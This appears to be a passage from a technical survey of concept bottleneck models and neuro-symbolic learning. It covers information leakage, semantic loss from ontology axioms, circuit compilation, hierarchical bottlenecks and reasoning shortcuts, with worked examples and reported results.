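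Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure leakage as the accuracy a model achieves beyond what the true concepts allow:

Λ = max(accuracy of the model − best accuracy from the true concepts, 0)

The experiment used small pictures of ten kinds of clothing and accessories, with eight general concepts such as "tops". T-shirts, pullovers and shirts all count as tops and nothing more specific, so even perfect concept labels allow an accuracy of only 60%. An ordinary bottleneck model reached 91%, a leakage of 31 percentage points. Replacing its concept scores with the true values lowered its accuracy to about 60%, because the model had relied on the errors in those scores.

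The names of a bottleneck's concepts can have little effect on its accuracy. In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) built a bottleneck from 60 random dictionary phrases, using CLIP to score how well each phrase matched an image. It classified the ten classes of CIFAR-10 with 89.2% accuracy, compared with about 91% for concepts chosen to suit the classes. The 60 scores evidently preserve most of the task-relevant information in CLIP's activation. Even when the concepts were chosen for the task, a flat bottleneck's explanation of one cat picture included "vehicle body paint" and "side doors". An earlier study, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), used post-hoc methods to trace concept scores back to the image and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful in it.

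One remedy is to round the scores to 0 or 1. In the clothing test, two models with rounded scores reached 52% and 58%, so they showed no leakage. Kalampalikis and colleagues keep the graded scores but let a designer draw a graph of which concepts may influence which other concepts and classes. In their graph, the class "T-shirt" depends only on "tops", so a score for "shoes" cannot affect it. Their model reached 57%.

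The researchers then removed parts of the graph to see what had stopped the leakage. Restricting which concepts each class could use was enough to stop it. Restricting only the relations among concepts left 30 points of leakage, or 8 if the scores of mutually exclusive concepts also had to sum to 1. An ontology that relates "tops" to "clothes" therefore does not guarantee that a classifier uses "tops" as intended.

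To recover the lost accuracy, Kalampalikis and colleagues added a side channel for information that the concepts omit, and randomly switched it off during training so that the model would rely on it less. Accuracy rose to 92.4%, almost the same as the 92.7% of an unrestricted network. But a prediction that uses the side channel no longer depends only on the concepts, and on this dataset no other source could have supplied the missing information.

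### From an axiom to a loss

Suppose the first stage gives a picture a score of 0.9 for "zebra" and 0.3 for "mammal". If one treats the scores as independent probabilities, there are four possible combinations:

| Zebra | Mammal | Probability | Allowed by Zebra ⊑ Mammal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | Yes |
| Yes | No | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | No |
| No | Yes | 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 | Yes |
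| No | No | 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 | Yes |

The scores violate the axiom with probability 0.63 and satisfy it with probability 0.37. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the axiom holds:

−ln 0.37 ≈ 0.99

The loss is −ln(1 − z(1 − m)), where z and m are the scores for "zebra" and "mammal". It is zero when the axiom certainly holds and grows without limit as a violation becomes certain. Its derivative is 1.89 with respect to z and −2.43 with respect to m, so training lowers z and raises m.

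Lowering the score for "zebra" to 0 would remove the loss completely, whatever the score for "mammal". *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes the general form of this failure, in which a network can satisfy "if P, then Q" by never predicting P. The risk is especially high when the axioms provide most of the supervision.

Labelling the picture "zebra" prevents this, because the only combination that fits both the label and the axiom is the first, with probability 0.27. The loss becomes −ln 0.27 ≈ 1.31, and training can reduce it only by raising both scores. The network therefore learns something about "mammal" from a picture that nobody labelled "mammal".

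### Compiling a whole ontology

With 30 terms there are more than a billion combinations, so a program cannot list them for every training image. Instead, it can compile the axioms into a circuit, a network of additions and multiplications that gives the same total. For the zebra axiom, the circuit computes

z × m + (1 − z) = 0.27 + 0.1 = 0.37

The circuit adds the probabilities of cases that exclude each other and multiplies the probabilities of parts that share no terms. One forward pass gives the overall probability, and a backward pass gives the derivatives for training. If an axiom contains a relation, the program first writes out the axiom for each named individual. However, the circuit can grow exponentially with the number of interacting terms.

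Lazzari and colleagues compare two ways of using a circuit. The soft way adds the semantic loss to the ordinary loss, which penalizes violations but does not prevent them. The hard way uses a semantic probabilistic layer, in which the network sets the circuit's weights and the layer outputs the most probable combination. Since the circuit gives forbidden combinations a probability of zero, the output always satisfies the axioms.

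They tested both on four artificial datasets, made of numbers instead of images, with a randomly generated ontology of ten classes and five relations. A prediction had to classify two individuals and name the relations between them. The ranges cover the four datasets:

| | Ordinary network | Semantic loss (λ = 0.001) | Semantic probabilistic layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions consistent with the ontology | 1–31% | 98–99.8% | 100% |
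| Predictions correct in every detail | 6–31% | 6–31% | 22–50% |

The semantic loss made nearly all predictions consistent but did not make more of them correct. A network can therefore make consistent predictions and still get most of them wrong. The hard layer improved both consistency and accuracy, probably because it can also represent how the labels depend on one another, whereas the semantic loss treats them as independent.

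Mashkova, Mohammedsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic learning over OWL 2 DL via consequence-based compilation to differentiable circuits*, extend this approach to the full logic behind OWL and to images. In one experiment, a network looked at computer-generated pictures of pizzas. Its training included labels for the toppings but not for classes such as "spicy" or "vegetarian", which the ontology defines by the toppings. One definition is

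NonVegetarian ≡ Pizza ⊓ ∃hasTopping.Meat

With the circuit, accuracy on the unlabelled classes rose from 45% to 92%, and the share of predictions that contradicted the ontology fell from 89% to 6%.

The result required two compromises. The pizza ontology has only 66 named classes, but its circuit ran out of memory for even one pizza, so the researchers used a fragment with two toppings. They also had to drop the open-world assumption, under which a pizza with no recorded meat might still have some. They treated the named toppings as the only possible ones so that the program could infer a class from the absence of a topping. Without this step, accuracy was 78%. SNOMED CT has hundreds of thousands of terms, far too many for such a circuit to currently handle as a whole.

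### Hierarchies inside the bottleneck

Other researchers impose a simpler structure, usually a hierarchy, which needs no circuit. They obtain it from quite different sources.

*Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning* (Vemuri, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) starts with a table of classes and attributes. The method pairs each set of classes with exactly the attributes its members share, such as zebra and tiger with "striped", and orders the pairs from general to specific. General attributes supervise early layers of the network, and specific ones supervise later layers. As an image passes through the layers, the set of possible classes shrinks, for example from all animals with fur and whiskers to cats and dogs.

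Wang and Paschke build a tree by clustering CLIP's average activation for each class, and a language model names the branches. Each branching point has its own small set of concepts, so a decision between cats and dogs cannot use "side doors". *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses two levels, such as "dog" and "Tibetan mastiff". The upper level comes from the dataset if it provides one; otherwise, GPT-4 groups the classes. *Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) starts with labels for general concepts only. A sparse autoencoder then finds more specific concepts within each one, such as types of ingredient and their varieties in pictures of kitchens.

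None of these hierarchies costs much accuracy, and some improve it:

| Model | Images | Accuracy | Best flat bottleneck in the same comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vemuri and colleagues | 100 ImageNet classes | 91.9% | 88.3% |
| Wang and Paschke | CIFAR-100 | 72.3% | 71.0% |
| Xie and colleagues | ImageNet | 75.5% | 75.3% |
| Hill and colleagues | Artificial kitchens | 58% | 60% |

Good accuracy does not show that a hierarchy is meaningful. When Wang and Paschke grouped the classes of CIFAR-10 at random, their model still reached 90.8%, compared with 92.3% for the tree from CLIP. The tree limits leakage mainly by giving each decision fewer concepts, which a meaningful hierarchy makes possible without losing accuracy. With 60 random phrases, the tree's accuracy was only 76.5%, against 89.2% for the flat bottleneck, but the two were about equally accurate when each of the tree's four branching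 points received as many random phrases as the whole flat model.

Vemuri and colleagues compared their lattice with a hierarchy from GPT-4 by switching off 1% of the attributes. On the ImageNet classes, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 60.6% with the lattice, but only from 91.5% to 89.2% with GPT-4's hierarchy. They interpret the smaller fall as a sign that the model using GPT-4's hierarchy had leaked information. The test is debatable, because a large fall after such a small change could also mean that the model is fragile. On a dataset of animals with attributes chosen by experts, both models lost less than one percentage point of accuracy.

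The benefit of a hierarchy is clearer when somebody corrects a mistake. If a model confuses a dog with an elephant, a general attribute is probably wrong, whereas confusing a dog with a cat suggests an error in a specific one. Vemuri and colleagues found the level at which the model ruled out the true class and corrected randomly chosen attributes there. This repaired more misclassifications than correcting attributes only at the last level. In the model by Xie and colleagues, correcting "cat" to "dog" at the upper level restricts the lower level to dog breeds, although they illustrate this with examples and do not measure it.

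Corrections can also spread through logical relations. In the model by Hill and colleagues, when a user marks "red apple" as present in a picture, "apple" is marked as present too. Other models, such as those in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), learn how concepts vary together and can adjust one when a user corrects another. Unlike a subclass relation, a correlation makes the second concept more likely but not certain. Hill and colleagues found that correcting the specific concepts often improved accuracy, though some corrections had no effect or reduced it.

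Training a classifier to make its predictions agree across levels does not guarantee that they will. Xie and colleagues penalise predictions that do not follow a path in the hierarchy. On ImageNet, this raised the share of predictions whose two levels agreed from 80.8% to 84.4%, so about one picture in six still received a lower-level label outside its predicted upper-level category. A hard layer, which allows only predictions that fit the hierarchy, would remove these contradictions, but it would not determine whether the label or the category was wrong.

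### Swapping "cat" and "dog"

The main objection to all training with axioms is that a network can satisfy them while attaching the words to the wrong things. Consider an ontology with three axioms:

Cat ⊑ Mammal

Dog ⊑ Mammal

Cat ⊓ Dog ⊑ ⊥

The three axioms stay the same if the words "cat" and "dog" are swapped. If a correct network's outputs for the two words are also swapped, it labels every cat a dog and every dog a cat, but it still satisfies the axioms and has the same semantic loss on every picture. Training with the axioms therefore doesn't favor the correct network over the swapped one. More pictures don't help, and neither do labels for "mammal", since cats and dogs are both mammals.

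An axiom that treats cats and dogs differently, such as "dogs bark and cats meow", breaks the symmetry only if something else fixes the meaning of its other terms. If "barking" and "meowing" are also outputs without labels, they can be swapped along with "cat" and "dog", and every axiom will still be true. The zebra axioms are also true of the multiples of 8 for the same reason, as noted earlier. Pictures narrow the possibilities, because a network can only attach words to differences that it can detect, but a network that separates cats from dogs perfectly can still swap their names.

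Researchers who study neuro-symbolic systems, in which a network detects concepts and rules derive a label from them, call such errors reasoning shortcuts. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define a reasoning shortcut as a way of assigning concepts that fits the training labels as well as possible but does not match the true concepts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces these shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, and gives an example with sums of digits where a network can swap 1 and 2 without violating any constraint.

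Marconato and colleagues also show how to count them. Let g be the true situation in a picture, α(g) the concepts that the network reports, and β the rule that turns concepts into a label. If the network treats all pictures of the same situation alike, the number of ways to get every training label right is the number of functions α for which

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every situation g in the training data

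The main example, in simplified form, is a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian, a red light or both, and may otherwise go. The training data include all four situations, labelled only "stop" or "go". To get every label right, the network must output "neither" when there is neither, but in each of the other three situations it can output "pedestrian", "red light" or "both". That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 functions from situations to concepts that fit the labels, of which one is correct and 26 are shortcuts.

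All 27 give perfect accuracy on "stop" and "go", so testing the labels cannot reveal the problem. It appears when the rules change. Suppose an ambulance uses the same network with an added rule that it may ignore red lights in an emergency. If the network reports pedestrians as red lights, the ambulance will not stop for them. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, point out that explanations and formal checks fail in the same way. The car's explanation would cite a red light when the car had stopped for a pedestrian, and a proof that it always stops for "pedestrian" would apply to whatever that output detects, which may not be pedestrians. People easily overlook this because the designer chose the names, and in ordinary programming a name means what the programmer intends.

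Mashkova and colleagues measured the effect with pairs of handwritten digits from 0 to 4. The second digit was always one more than the first, except that 0 followed 4, and none of the pictures were labelled with their digit. When the training data also included facts about whether the digits were even or prime, the ontology allowed only one reading of each pair. The network then identified 99% of the digits, compared with 25% for a network trained without the ontology.

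When the data specified only that one digit followed the other, five readings were possible, because adding the same number to every digit (and starting again after 4) preserves the order. Accuracy was 18%, slightly below the 20% expected from guessing. 78% of the network's pairs violated the order, so it did not learn even a wrong reading consistently. The ontology and the type of network were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the additional facts.

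### Labelled examples and other remedies

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues list several ways to reduce the number of shortcuts. Their formula shows how much each would help the car:

| Added to the training | Functions left |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 |
| One picture labelled "pedestrian, no red light" | 9 |
| A requirement to report different concepts in different situations | 6 |
| A second task, in which an ambulance stops only for pedestrians | 4 |
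| One labelled picture for each of the three situations with a pedestrian, a red light or both | 1 |

The requirement to report different concepts for different situations idealises the effect of training a network to reconstruct the picture from its concepts, since a network that merges two situations cannot reconstruct both. This training needs no labels, but it cannot prevent the network from swapping "pedestrian" and "red light", because the swap loses no information. The second task rules out the swap and leaves open only whether the network reports a red light correctly when there is also a pedestrian.

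More axioms help if they remove an ambiguity of this kind. An expert could add hundreds of axioms about mammals without helping a network tell which animals are the cats. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) reports that adding ontology information improved results only where it resolved something the task labels had left ambiguous.

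Labelled examples are the most direct remedy, and a few can be enough. Nine pairs of digits from 1 to 9 add up to 10, and a label that gives only the sum doesn't show which pair is correct. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) explains that one labelled image per digit resolves this, because only one pair will look like the examples. In the case of the cats and dogs, one labelled cat could be enough if the network already separates the two animals.

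The count of functions is optimistic because it assumes that one labelled picture determines how the network classifies every picture of the same situation. Real networks generalise from whatever the examples share. If all the labelled pedestrians are on crosswalks, the network may learn to detect crosswalks, just as linear classifiers trained on horses relied on the surroundings. Like a probe set for a CAV, the labelled examples must therefore vary in everything except the concept. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) discusses the limits of both reconstruction and concept labels as remedies.

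If nobody can supply labels, a network's probabilities should at least reflect the uncertainty. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes the ideal as giving equal probability to all the readings that the data cannot distinguish. Mashkova and colleagues tried this with pictures that did not show the sex of three people, using axioms that allowed four combinations. On a scale where 0 means the four are equally probable, a network with the usual loss scored 0.99, and a version that began with the four combinations listed by the circuit scored 0.02. The second network's output does not identify the correct combination, but it shows a user that more than one is possible.

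The pizza experiment combined examples, which fix what a concept refers to, with axioms, which constrain what can be inferred about it. Labelled pictures tied the names of the toppings to the network's visual input, and the network then acquired "vegetarian" and "spicy" from their definitions, without any labelled pictures of those classes. A network could likewise acquire "zebra" from Harnad's definition, but the result would be only as reliable as the definition and the examples for "horse" and "stripes".
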